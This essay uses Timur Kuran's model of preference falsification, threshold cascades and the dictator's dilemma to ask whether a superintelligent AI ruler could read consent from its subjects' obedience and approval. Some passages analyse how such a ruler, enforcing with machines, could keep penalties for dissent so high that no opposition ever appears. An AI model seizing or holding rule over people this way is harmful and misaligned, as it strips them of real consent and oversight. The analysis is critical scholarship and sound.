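# Preference falsification and inferring consent from behavior under a powerful ruler

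## Reading consent from behavior: the question and its terms

Preference falsification means showing others a preference that differs from one's private preference because of perceived pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) used the idea to explain why some revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a privately hated regime can have wide public support until a small shock brings it down. If an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human came to rule, or offered to, it might justify its rule by inferring consent from people's behavior. Kuran's work gives a reason to doubt that inference, because the ruler's power affects how people behave.

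Suppose a superintelligence governs a country well. Hospitals have short queues, wages rise and the courts are honest. Almost everyone obeys the law. Nobody marches in protest, and when the ruler asks people whether they approve of its government, 97% say they do. The ruler concludes that the people consent to its rule.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field of interest. Such a ruler will have conducted its survey competently, but the conclusion requires more than an accurate count. The 97% must mean what they say and must have had a real chance to refuse. The ruler must not have produced their approval itself. And approving of a government must amount to consenting to it, or at least be good evidence of consent.

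Kuran defines a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference as the one they convey to others, including the ruler. In choosing what to convey, people weigh the rewards and punishments for stating a view against the discomfort of stating one they do not hold. The 97% in the example measures public preference. Nobody in the example has observed the share who would back the ruler in a truly secret ballot, which could be the same or much lower.

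### Approving of a ruler and consenting to one

Consent changes what one person may do to another. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) gives the example of someone late for a flight who asks to borrow a car. Before the owner agrees, the traveler has a duty not to take the car. By agreeing, the owner waives the right behind that duty, so taking the car no longer wrongs the owner in the way it would have. Similarly, consent to a government would make it rightful for the government to use power in ways that would otherwise wrong the people under it.

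In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), A. John Simmons separates actual consent, which people have given, from hypothetical consent, which they would give under some stated condition. Actual consent may be express, as when someone signs or raises a hand, or tacit, as when someone gives it through conduct, including silence or inaction. For Simmons, conduct counts as tacit consent only if it is a morally significant choice in a situation that offers a clear choice without coercion. Binding consent of any form also requires that people know the important facts, intend to consent, are competent to do so and act voluntarily. What they agree to must itself be acceptable, which rules out an agreement to become a slave.

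Staying in a country is the oldest example of supposed tacit consent. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, contrasts two versions of it. John Locke thought that merely being within a government's territory, and so enjoying its roads and protection, was enough to count as consent. In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens argue that the city asked each man to choose when he came of age. If he disliked the city, he could take his property and go wherever he liked, so by staying he consented. Simmons finds the Athenian version much more plausible, but observes that modern states almost never ask their residents to choose.

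Simmons argues that much of the confusion comes from mixing up two senses of the word "consent." It can mean an attitude of approval or an act, and only the act can create obligations. Either can occur without the other. A voter may approve warmly of a government and vote with no thought of authorizing anything. An outlaw may have agreed to a government's authority years ago and now work to bring it down, but the change in feeling does not cancel the agreement. So even if every answer to the superintelligence's survey is sincere, the survey has measured approval and has not shown that anyone performed the act of consenting.

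Preferring one ruler to the alternatives is even further from consent. The owner of the car might prefer that a careful neighbor take it rather than a reckless stranger, but a neighbor who knows this and drives off without asking has still taken the car without permission. Likewise, a population could rank the superintelligence above every government it has known without having consented to its rule. The ranking may be a good reason to think the arrangement beneficial, but it depends on which alternatives people considered. If they can picture only the corrupt administration that came before, a high rank is little evidence about whether they would accept this ruler given a wider choice.

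The ruler could reply that it never meant actual consent, only that people would have agreed if asked, and that their contentment shows this. In his 1979 book, Simmons accepts that some acts "imply consent" in the sense that they show the person would have consented if asked, but he denies that such acts are consent. According to the later Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, one kind of hypothetical consent can justify an act in its own right, namely what real people would have agreed to had they been able. The standard case is medical treatment for an unconscious patient. On this account, appeals to what fully rational people would accept, or to what people would have agreed to if pressed, are really claims that the arrangement is good.

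The patient's case does not seem to apply to a ruler of waking adults, because the ruler can ask them whether they consent. The ruler might reply that its own power makes an honest answer impossible, so its subjects are in effect unable to consent and it must work out what they would have said. But it would have to predict their answer from what they say and do under that same power, so the same problem affects the prediction.

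Philosophers disagree about whether a ruler could detect consent by reading people's minds. On what Renzo calls the mental state view, a person consents by forming a certain state of mind, such as mentally waiving a claim, and telling the other party only reports that consent. A ruler with good enough instruments could then, in principle, detect consent that nobody had voiced. On the behavioral view, a person has not consented until they have communicated the waiver or, in a weaker version, tried to. Renzo takes a position between them, on which full consent requires the mental state and also requires the other party to be sensitive to its presence. All three positions treat a waiver as the relevant state, and liking a government is different from waiving a claim against it. Finding contentment in 97% of brains with a scanner would therefore do little more than the survey did to establish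 consent.

A superintelligence should also have little trouble predicting which situations people would call consensual, since much weaker systems can already reproduce some of these judgments. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated with language models an experiment by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers on consent obtained by lies. Sommers had found that people see more consent when the lie concerns terms that matter to the victim than when it concerns the basic nature of what the victim is agreeing to, even though they grant that the first sort of lie would matter more to the victim. Legal doctrine points the other way, yet seven of the eight models made both judgments as people did. But these are onlookers' judgments of a situation already described to them. The superintelligence must also establish what its subjects think and what they were free to do, which such a description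 takes for granted.

### How power separates behavior from consent

The ruler can observe obedience, stated approval in surveys and elections, and the absence of protest. If it monitors communications, it can also read private messages, and with cameras or wearable sensors it can record physiological signals such as heart rate and facial tension. A private message reveals more than a survey answer only as long as its sender thinks that nobody except the recipient is reading it. Most people can control their survey answers more easily than their pulse, but a racing pulse shows only that a person is agitated, not what they are agitated about.

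A ruler's power can make any of this evidence an unreliable sign of consent, because people hide what they think. This can happen even if the ruler threatens nobody. Sparrow observes that people living alongside even a kind superintelligence would have a strong incentive to pander to it, since they could never be certain it would stay kind. Some of the 97% may have reasoned that approving was safer than criticizing.

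People may also comply, without lying about their views, because they have no real option to refuse. If the ruler deducts a tax before a woman's wages reach her, her payment shows neither support nor opposition, and she might say so frankly if asked. The relevant fact is her choice set, the options she actually had when she acted. *Consent Under Pressure* (Millum, 2013) states the standard view in ethics that consent is invalid when it is coerced by the party receiving it. Millum adds that some threats are too weak to invalidate consent and that others are legitimate. An overwhelming ruler's existence therefore does not by itself void every agreement. A defender of the ruler's mandate can argue that its penalties are ordinary and lawful, and the dispute is then about whether people could refuse and reasonably bear the consequences.

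Or people may come to want what they are given. Philosophers use the term adaptive preference for a sincere preference that someone forms by adjusting to the options that power leaves open. Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, describes a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, say and do in each setting. By choosing the setting, the babysitter largely chooses the child's answer. Kumar argues that the powerful party can manipulate any indicator of a subject's wishes, even inadvertently, and that good intentions do not remove the problem. A superintelligence that picks a school curriculum or the order of items in a news feed is in the babysitter's position toward millions of adults. Kuran's 1989 model does not cover this case, because it takes private preferences as given and describes only how people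 display them. If preferences have adapted, a truly secret ballot might also return 97%.

Better measurement would help more in some of these cases than in others. A perfect lie detector would expose hidden dissent, but it would find nothing in the case of a woman whose tax the ruler deducts at source, because she has told no lie. It would also show that a citizen whose preferences have adapted to the ruler's power is sincere.

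### Bias and lack of information

A ruler's evidence can be biased or uninformative, and the ruler should respond differently to each problem. If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms heavy, its owner can correct the bias by subtracting two. But if the needle is stuck at seventy, the owner can't learn their weight from the scale, however many times they step on it.

The survey can be like either scale. Assume that everyone who supports the ruler says so, and that each opponent pretends to support it with probability *q*, the concealment rate. If *p* is the share who truly support it, the share *s* who express approval is

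*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*,

and therefore, as long as *q* is below 1,

*p* = (*s* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

With *s* at 97%, a concealment rate of 50% puts true support at 94%, so the survey was nearly right. A rate of 90% puts true support at 70%. At 95%, true support is 40%, and most of the country opposes a ruler that 97% of it praises. The raw figure is biased in all these cases, and a ruler that knew *q* could correct it. Questioning more people would not remove the bias. A random sample of a million would measure the 97% to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but the gap between 97% and 40% would remain.

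If every opponent conceals, *q* is 1 and approval is 100% whether true support is 90% or 10%. No correction is possible, because the answers no longer vary with true support. A ruler that sees 97% approval but doesn't know *q* has a related problem, since true support could be anywhere from zero to 97%. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the same observations are compatible with several different truths, and more observations of the same kind would not show which one is true.

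The remedy for a biased figure is to measure the concealment, for instance by asking some people the question in a form that hides each person's answer, and then adjust for it. If the figure is uninformative, the ruler has to change the conditions under which people act. When nobody can refuse to obey, obedience doesn't show who would have refused, so the ruler would have to create a way to refuse without penalty and see who uses it. Adaptive preferences fit neither case neatly. The ruler's estimate of what people want may be both accurate and precise, but it remains unclear how much authority the ruler can draw from wants that its own choices formed.

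### Writing on the question so far

Very little writing addresses this problem for a superintelligence. Kumar comes nearest to stating it, in a short post that asks readers to point out any progress toward a solution. The AI Alignment Forum's topic page, *Consent*, lists three posts, including Kumar's. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) apply explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent to the use of AI in government, but they treat AI as a tool human institutions use to exercise power and leave AI as a party to the contract for future work.

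Two philosophical papers consider an AI that holds power itself. Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be a master, since people would be free only as long as it allowed. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether authority can be legitimate when the ruler's abilities radically exceed those of the governed, and notes that such a ruler could anticipate and shape the measures people would use to judge its record. Rost's concern is what the governed can learn about the ruler, whereas the example of the 97% depends on what the ruler can learn about the governed, a question neither paper develops.

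None of this work starts from Kuran's theory, whose cases are revolutions against human governments. Applying the theory directly to a superintelligence is little developed, and anyone who does so has to argue for steps that no published study has tested. People might fear such a ruler less than they feared the Shah's police, or it might detect their real opinions in a way that no secret police could.

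## Kuran's model of hidden dissent and sudden revolution

Well-informed people have failed to foresee some revolutions. In early 1978, the CIA and even Ayatollah Khomeini did not see how close the Shah of Iran was to losing power. Kuran explains such failures with a model of one decision, whether to side publicly with the government or with its opponents. The model represents possible ways of ordering society as points on a line from 0 to 1. The government's position is 0 and an organized opposition's is 1, and the leaders of both sides never change their positions. Everyone else has a private preference, *x*, somewhere on the line, and chooses which side to support publicly.

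These open declarations determine who rules. Kuran averages them, giving more weight to influential people, and calls the result collective sentiment. A lieutenant in the capital, for example, counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. As collective sentiment moves toward the opposition, the government has to make larger concessions, and once the opposition has more than half, it dominates the government.

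### Why each person has a threshold

Kuran writes the trade-off between reputation and honesty as a sum of two terms. If *S* is the share of people someone expects to side openly with the opposition, then supporting the government is worth

*f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

to them, and supporting the opposition is worth

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*).

Here *f* is the reputational payoff from being known as a supporter of the government, and *F* is the payoff from being known as a supporter of the opposition. Each payoff grows with the number of people on that side. *N* is the value of integrity. It is highest when a person's public stand matches their private preference exactly, *N*(1), and lowest when the two are opposites, *N*(0).

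Neither expression includes how good life would be under either side. Kuran leaves this out because one person's stand has almost no effect on who rules. A worker who would benefit greatly from a revolution gets that benefit whether or not they march, and marching is dangerous. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) traces this "paradox of revolution" to the economists Mancur Olson and Gordon Tullock. In Tullock's theory, people join a revolt as soon as joining benefits them more than staying loyal, even if they find its program abominable. Kuran adds *N*, which explains why some supporters of the Shah held out at great risk to themselves even after he had fallen.

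Comparing the two expressions, a person sides with the opposition when

*N*(*x*) − *N*(1 − *x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) − *F*(*S*).

The left side is the integrity they gain by opposing the government. It depends only on their private preference and grows the more they favor the opposition. The right side is the reputational penalty for opposing. The penalty shrinks as *S* grows, because the government then has fewer supporters and the opposition has more. Each person therefore has a threshold, the level of open opposition at which the penalty is low enough for them to join.

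As an invented example, suppose that *N*(*z*) = *z* and that the penalty is 1.2 − 2*S*. A person's threshold is then 1.1 − *x*. Someone who wholly favors the opposition (*x* = 1) joins once open opposition reaches 10%, and someone in the middle joins at 60%. A person at *x* = 0.25, who mostly likes the government, joins at 85%, because by then public loyalty is penalized more than opposition. A wholehearted supporter of the government (*x* = 0) has a threshold of 110% and never joins.

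Suppose the whole population is at *x* = 1. Everyone wants the government gone and would say so if 10% of the others did, but nobody will go first. If they all expect no open opposition, there will be none, and the government will have unanimous public support even though nobody privately supports it.

The same arithmetic shows how a government can bring on open dissent by becoming milder. If it cuts the penalty to 0.8 − 2*S*, every threshold drops by 20 percentage points, and the people at *x* = 1 now speak out even if they expect to be alone. Kuran cites Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that the most dangerous moment for a bad government is when it starts to reform, and argues that relaxed repression helped set off the French and Iranian revolutions. If criticism rises after a reform, a ruler therefore can't tell from the rise alone whether people like the ruler less or fear the ruler less.

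### How a small change starts a cascade

In *Now out of Never* (1991), a paper on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, Kuran describes an imaginary society of ten people. Their thresholds, in percent, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person with a threshold of 0 opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition is at 10%. The next two people will join only once opposition reaches 20%, so they stay silent, and so does everyone after them.

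Suppose one of those two has an unpleasant encounter with an official, and their threshold falls from 20 to 10. That person now joins the lone protester, which brings open opposition to 20%. This is enough for the other person with a threshold of 20 to join, which brings it to 30%, and the person with a threshold of 30 follows. The cascade continues until nine of the ten people openly oppose the government and only the person with a threshold of 100 still supports it.

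The result depends on details that nobody can see. If the third person in the original society had a threshold of 30 instead of 20, open opposition would still start at 10%. But if the second person's threshold then dropped to 10, as before, that person would join and the cascade would end there, because the next person would join only once opposition reached 30%.

| Thresholds of the ten people (%) | Open opposition settles at |
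|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| 0, **10**, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |

Before the incident, the two societies look the same from outside, with one protester in each. Even their average thresholds are almost equal, at 47 and 48. To predict which one would have a revolution, an observer would need to know the threshold of one particular silent person. Kuran and Romero (2019) argue in *The Logic of Revolutions* that people rarely foresee revolutions because the things that decide whether a person will join a protest are largely unobservable. The protesters cannot observe them either. Kuran said in Mounk's interview, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, that the first person to speak out does not know whether a second will follow, and the second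 does not know whether a third will. He added that a Tunisian street vendor set off an uprising by setting himself on fire in December 2010, but dozens of people had done the same before him without that result.

In his 1989 paper, Kuran proposes revolutionary potential as a measure of how close a society is to such a collapse. It is the rise in open opposition that a revolution would bring minus the rise in expected opposition needed to start one, with the difference divided by the largest rise possible. Consider three societies where nobody openly opposes the government. In the first, a cascade would start once people expected more than 50% opposition and would carry opposition to 80%, so the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In the second, an expectation of 20% would be enough to start a cascade and everyone would end up joining, so the potential is 0.8. In the third, which Kuran also describes,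 no change in expectations, however large, could start a revolution, so the potential is zero.

Discontent can also grow without becoming visible. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population comes to favor the opposition completely, but nobody speaks out, because the penalty for going first is too high. Kuran cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly's finding that the level of collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 did not correlate with the degree of mass discontent.

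A cascade also doesn't give an accurate count of private opponents. The nine people in open opposition may include some who liked the old government and joined only because staying out had become unsafe. The 90% figure is therefore another measure of public preference, taken when people were under pressure to oppose the government instead of support it. Kuran argues that new revolutionary regimes understand this, and that it helps explain why they so often persecute people who marched for them. Khomeini's government, for example, had reason to suspect that many in the crowd did not want an Islamic state.

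### The greengrocer's sign

The 1991 paper draws on *The Power of the Powerless*, an essay by the Czech playwright and dissident Václav Havel. Havel describes a greengrocer who puts a sign in the shop window that reads "Workers of the world, unite!" The greengrocer has no particular interest in uniting the world's workers, but the sign came with the vegetables, everyone displays such signs, and refusing could lead to trouble. By displaying it, the greengrocer signals obedience and a wish to be left in peace.

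A woman who stops at the shop hardly notices the sign, but she has probably hung a similar slogan in her office corridor. Havel argues that each of them helps make the other conform. When every other window has a sign, a bare one stands out. In Kuran's terms, even if the greengrocer hates the system, his sign lowers everyone else's estimate of *S* and so raises the penalty they expect for dissenting.

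For this reason *f* rises with the number of people on the government's side. Kuran's 1989 paper mentions the camaraderie, social support and sense of importance that members of a movement give one another, and someone who leaves loses all of these. In the 2024 interview, Mounk suggested that people mostly fear embarrassment at the next dinner party. Kuran replied that formal punishment and social disapproval both matter. He said dinner parties can also weaken conformity, because guests may notice that private opinion is shifting before anyone says so in public.

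A ruler cannot remove all of this pressure by promising not to punish critics. The promise lowers the part of *f* that the ruler controls, but not the part that comes from employers, colleagues and relatives. Those people might go on shunning critics because they support the ruler or want to be seen as supporters. Applying this to a superintelligence is an inference from the model, but it doesn't assume anything unusual about the ruler. The greengrocer's neighbors would shun critics even under a kind government, as long as each believed that the others expected it.

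Since *S* is an expectation, information about hidden opinion can cause a revolution. If 20% opposition is enough to start a cascade, news that 20% of people secretly oppose the government could bring it down. This may be why every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a warning that it was only for poll-takers and their collaborators, who must not show it even to friends. Kuran cites the bulletin in a note to *Now out of Never*.

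### Why revolutions look inevitable afterward

After a revolution, people have new reasons to misreport what they thought. It is safer to appear to have opposed the old government for years, so they claim to have lost faith in it earlier than they did and exaggerate the risks they took. Former officials say they served only out of fear. Kuran compares this to the way more people claim, after an election, to have voted for the winner than actually did.

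Historians then use ordinary mental shortcuts to interpret this record. Once a revolution has happened, facts that fit it, such as strikes, are easier to recall than facts that don't. Marxist historians of 1917 point to the strikes of the preceding decades. They tend to overlook that there were far fewer strikes in the last decade before the revolution than in the previous decade, and that the war had brought a wave of support for the Tsar. People also expect large events to have large causes, so a food queue and a misjudged troop movement seem too trivial to explain the end of a dynasty. In experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who knew how something had turned out overestimated what they and others could have predicted. Training reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

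A person or system that studied memoirs and histories of past revolutions to learn how to detect hidden dissent would find plenty of warning signs, but many of these became visible, or came to be seen as warnings, only after the fact. Avoiding this problem requires documents written before anyone knew the outcome, such as the pre-revolutionary minutes, petitions and government files on which Tocqueville almost entirely based his study of the French Revolution.

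### Thresholds and information

The sociologist Mark Granovetter used thresholds before Kuran did, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds running from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 instead has a threshold of 2, only one person riots. The two crowds are nearly identical, but a reporter who saw only the results might conclude that the first was made up of radicals and the second of solid citizens.

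Bystanders in Granovetter's model need not be hiding anything, since a person may stay out of a riot because it is risky and say so. In Kuran's model, a person's threshold depends on their private preferences and on how much it bothers them to misrepresent those preferences. People whose thresholds have not been reached are therefore actively showing support that they may not feel, so Kuran's model is the relevant one for a ruler who treats shows of support as consent.

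The political scientist Susanne Lohmann instead treats protest as a source of information. In her theory, each citizen knows only part of how bad the government is, and a protest shows them something about what others have experienced. Citizens consider who is protesting as well as how many. Committed radicals would march against almost any government, so their presence reveals little, while a crowd of ordinary people suggests that something is badly wrong. Lohmann applied the theory to 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. According to *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, a recent essay on her study, people with strong grievances came first, when repression was most likely, and their turnout then drew in moderates.

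In Kuran's 1989 model, a growing crowd makes it safer to express an opinion that people already hold, while in Lohmann's it can also change the opinion. If Lohmann is right, suppressing protest both hides people's judgment of a ruler and deprives them of information they need to form it. Even a truly secret ballot might then show support that people would withdraw if they knew what had happened to others. People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a crowd. Ellis and Fender (2011) build on Lohmann's model in *Information Cascades and Revolutionary Regime Transitions* and show that cascades can rest on errors that leave everyone worse off. A ruler's fall in such a cascade would not prove that people had good reason to reject the ruler.

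### Objections to the model

The 1989 model takes private preferences as given, so a critic can object that people who spend years repeating praise, and hearing nothing else, may come to believe it. Kuran accepts this. Even in the 1989 paper, one of a revolutionary leader's jobs is to change what people privately want, and he adds in a note to the 1991 paper that falsification distorts public discussion and, through it, the development of private preferences. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of Kuran's later argument, gives the example that someone who has never heard that women should have the same education as men may never think of it. Accepting the objection makes the theory more realistic, but it also makes private preference a less independent standard for judging a ruler's support.

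Another objection is that politics has more than one dimension. Someone might welcome a ruler's hospitals and detest its control of the schools, and a single number between 0 and 1 cannot represent both attitudes. Kuran replies that people often reduce complicated programs to a single scale, such as left and right. He also assumes that nobody does best by taking a position between the two sides, arguing that political parties deal harshly with independent minds. These simplifications are reasonable for a revolution, in which people eventually have to choose a side, but less so for consent, because a person can consent to some of a ruler's powers and refuse others.

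*Never out of Now* challenges the assumption that people ignore the likely outcome when they decide what to say. Using surveys from before and after the Arab Spring, the study finds evidence that criticism of the government decreased in some authoritarian countries after revolutions succeeded elsewhere. The proposed explanation is that people who fear what might replace the government become more careful about criticizing it once a revolution seems possible. In Kuran's model, by contrast, a higher expected share of opposition can only encourage dissent. The finding makes silence even harder to interpret, because a citizen may dislike a government, keep quiet about it, and still sincerely prefer it to a civil war.

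The model is also hard to test in advance, because a believer can explain calm as hidden dissent and an uprising as that dissent coming into the open. A defender of a popular ruler could fairly complain that this lets people dismiss any amount of approval. But the model implies only that unanimous support is weak evidence either way, not that quiet countries are discontented.

Kuran makes one general prediction in the title of *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). If revolutions come as a surprise because people conceal their views, such surprises will continue. In the 1989 paper, Kuran also argues that data on hidden preferences were scarce partly because nobody had a theory that called for them, and points to work at the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organization, on measuring the gap between private and public opinion. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*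 (2019) later tested the theory's logic by simulating artificial populations that follow Kuran's rules. Once the researchers had filled in details that the original theory left open, the simulations produced rare, sweeping cascades. These results show that the theory is coherent, but they cannot establish how many people in any real country are hiding their views.

Kuran recognizes that even with better measurement, announcing that a country has high revolutionary potential might start a revolution or prompt the government to prevent one. In the second case, nobody would learn whether the measurement had been right.

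### When dissent never pays

The most that anyone in the model can gain in integrity by opposing the government is *N*(1) − *N*(0), which is the gain of a person at *x* = 1. Suppose that

*f*(1 − *S*) − *F*(*S*) > *N*(1) − *N*(0)

at every value of *S* from 0 to 1. The penalty for dissent then exceeds the gain for every person at every level of opposition. Nobody dissents openly, and no shock to expectations can start a cascade, because each person would stay silent even if they expected everyone else to speak. In the earlier numerical example, a ruler could bring this about by raising the penalty from 1.2 − 2*S* to 3.2 − 2*S*. The most determined opponent's threshold would go from 10% to 110%. This limiting case is an inference from Kuran's equations, and so is its application to a superintelligence.

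Human governments would struggle to meet the condition when *S* is high. As *S* approaches 1, *f* approaches *f*(0), the reward that a government can offer when nobody publicly supports it. By then its police, soldiers and clerks have joined the other side, and it has few people left to carry out its threats. In Petrograd in 1917, the regiments meant to control the crowds fell apart on contact with them. A superintelligence that enforced its rule with machines would not depend on anyone's loyalty, so it could keep the penalty high even if the whole population turned against it.

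Kuran's assumption that power rests on collective sentiment, which he traces back at least to David Hume, would also not hold for such a ruler. Under that assumption, a government that loses enough public support loses power, and people can then talk about what they used to hide. Much of Kuran's evidence comes from what people disclosed after a government fell. For example, historians learned how many Iranians had resented joining the Shah's party from accounts written after his fall. If a ruler cannot fall, this kind of evidence never appears. Its subjects' dissent could stay hidden for as long as it rules, and an outside observer would see the same calm as under a truly popular ruler.

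Kuran gives everyone the same *N*, but some real people will accept prison or death rather than say something they do not believe, and the model's committed activists never conceal their views. So a few open dissidents would probably remain under almost any penalty. If they make up 3% of the population and everyone else's threshold is above that, the other 97% will express approval, whether most of them are content or would vote against the ruler in a truly secret ballot.

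In Kuran's model, people decide whether to speak based on the payoffs they expect. A ruler that doesn't depend on public support has nothing to fear from criticism, so it could leave critics alone. If the penalty really were close to zero, people who disliked the ruler would have little reason to hide it. But, as Sparrow points out, nobody could be certain that a kind superintelligence would stay kind, so people might still expect to be punished for speaking.

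## What displays of support tell a ruler as its power grows

When people praise a ruler out of fear, the ruler learns little from the praise. The economist Ronald Wintrobe built a theory of dictatorship around this problem. In *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), he retells a story about the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities regularly sent Nero every prize from their music contests, and their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded loudly. Nero announced that only the Greeks really listened to music. He could not have used force or money to find out whether they admired his playing or clapped because he was emperor.

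Wintrobe concluded that power makes a dictator less secure. The more people fear a ruler, the less they criticize it, so the ruler knows less about who wants it gone. This is known as the dictator's dilemma. But a large secret police also makes a ruler more secure by helping it stop a revolt. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues compare the two effects using a small formal model in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2024; published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2026). They open with the example of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, who was visibly shocked when a crowd jeered him four days before his death.

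### How much a show of support is worth

The model has two players, a ruler and an organized opposition. The ruler is either popular or unpopular with the citizens, and neither player knows which. Both start with the same estimate, *p*, of the probability that the ruler is popular. (In the survey example earlier, *p* was the share of people who supported the ruler.) Both then see one public sign of support or discontent, such as a rally. The ruler decides whether to mobilize its security forces, and the opposition sees that decision before choosing whether to challenge the ruler. The ruler falls only if it is unpopular, has not mobilized and faces a challenge.

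A popular ruler in this model always sees a show of support. An unpopular one sees it with probability *q*, the concealment rate, which is zero when there is no repression and approaches 1 as repression increases. Gehlbach and colleagues connect *q* to Kuran's theory in a footnote. They assume that lying about one's views is more unpleasant for some people than for others, and that the penalty for open opposition equals the regime's repressiveness. People conceal their opposition if they find lying less unpleasant than the penalty, so more people conceal it as the regime becomes more repressive.

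Imagine 100 rulers, of whom 30 are popular, so *p* is 0.3. All 30 see a show of support. If *q* is 0.5, so do 35 of the 70 unpopular rulers. Of the 65 rulers who hear applause, 30 are popular, or 46%. In general, the probability that a ruler is popular after a show of support is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

| Concealment rate *q* | Popular rulers who see support | Unpopular rulers who see support | Probability that an applauded ruler is popular |
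|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 7 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 35 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 63 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 0.30 |

With no repression, applause proves that the ruler is popular. When all opponents conceal their views (*q* = 1), applause gives the ruler no reason to change its estimate of its popularity. If the true rate of concealment is 0.9 but the ruler assumes it is 0.1, it will think it has an 81% chance of being popular when the correct figure is 32%. A ruler could easily make this mistake by measuring concealment while it was weak and still using that figure after it became powerful.

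In the model, a single show of discontent proves that a ruler is unpopular, however repressive the regime is, because popular rulers never face one. Such displays become rarer as repression increases, with 35 of the 100 rulers facing one at *q* = 0.5 and 7 at *q* = 0.9. Real popular rulers also have critics, so an actual protest would be weaker evidence of unpopularity.

When everyone would applaud regardless of their views, the ruler's confidence in its popularity depends entirely on the prior probability *p*, which may be high. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022), the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who has lived under such regimes, complains that theorists tend to assume autocrats lack real support and ignore what they do to earn it. He notes that average Chinese incomes have increased sixfold since 1978, and finds it hard to believe that people support the Communist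 Party because it manipulates information. If a ruler has governed so well that *p* is 0.9, it can be 90% confident that it is popular. But that confidence comes from its record on incomes and would be the same without the applause. A good record is also evidence of approval, which falls short of consent.

Displays can still help a ruler tell individuals apart. Crabtree, Kern and Siegel (2020), in *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma*, model a dictator who chooses subordinates by watching how they take part in a personality cult. People find it unpleasant to give extravagant flattery they don't mean, but less so if they are loyal or unscrupulous, and a dictator may want either quality in an official. The dictator has to keep asking for more extreme flattery because people get used to the old kind. Flattery would be a poor test of whether a population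 consents, since an unscrupulous person can pass it while privately opposing the ruler.

Mass displays of support can also be evidence of a ruler's power. Communist governments reported 99% turnout in elections with a single list of candidates. Przeworski argues that these results showed everyone the state's ability to coerce people, but not how much support it had.

### Why counting everyone does not solve the problem

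A rally is a single observation, and a superintelligence could collect far more. It could record what every citizen says and does, and count the people who oppose it openly. If each opponent hides with probability *q*, then

share openly dissenting = share opposed × (1 − *q*).

Suppose the ruler finds that exactly 1% of the population dissents openly. Many combinations of opposition and concealment would produce that figure:

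| Share opposed to the ruler | Concealment rate *q* |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.99 |

In a country of 100 million people, a million dissent openly in every row. If the population were ten times larger, ten million would, and all four rows would still fit. This is the same identification problem as in the survey example, because the ruler has measured the product of two numbers perfectly but cannot work out either number from it.

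More data would help a ruler that already knew *q*. If *q* is 0.98, the ruler can estimate the share of people opposed by multiplying the share who openly dissent by 50, which also multiplies any sampling error by 50. An estimate that 50% are opposed would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points in a random sample of 10,000 people, and about one point in a sample of a million. A small error in *q* would distort the estimate much more. If the ruler thinks *q* is 0.97, it will estimate that a third of the population opposes it, and if it thinks *q* is 0.99, it will estimate that everyone does. The ruler therefore has to know *q* more precisely as opponents hide their views more often.

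Large samples can give false confidence even when respondents have no ruler to deceive. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared two very large American surveys with official vaccination counts. In March 2021 the surveys overestimated uptake in the states by 16 and 9 percentage points, and conventional formulas for uncertainty made these figures look more reliable than they were. The surveys were biased because their respondents did not represent the country, and the size of the samples did not correct this.

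Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals, and they have a partial solution. If an observer sees ten birds at a site, there may be ten birds that are always visible, or 100 that each have a one-in-ten chance of being seen. *spAbundance* (2023), a software package for estimating animal numbers, requires repeat visits to at least some sites. Ten always-visible birds will give a count of ten on every visit, while the count for 100 elusive birds will vary, often between about seven and 13. The amount of variation shows how hard the birds are to see.

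The ecologists' method works because a bird hidden on one visit may be in plain sight on the next. Repeated surveys would not help the ruler in this way, because a person who hides their opposition for fear of losing their job will usually have the same fear at the next survey. The ruler would see roughly the same million dissenters each time, and might take the steady count as a sign that everyone else was content.

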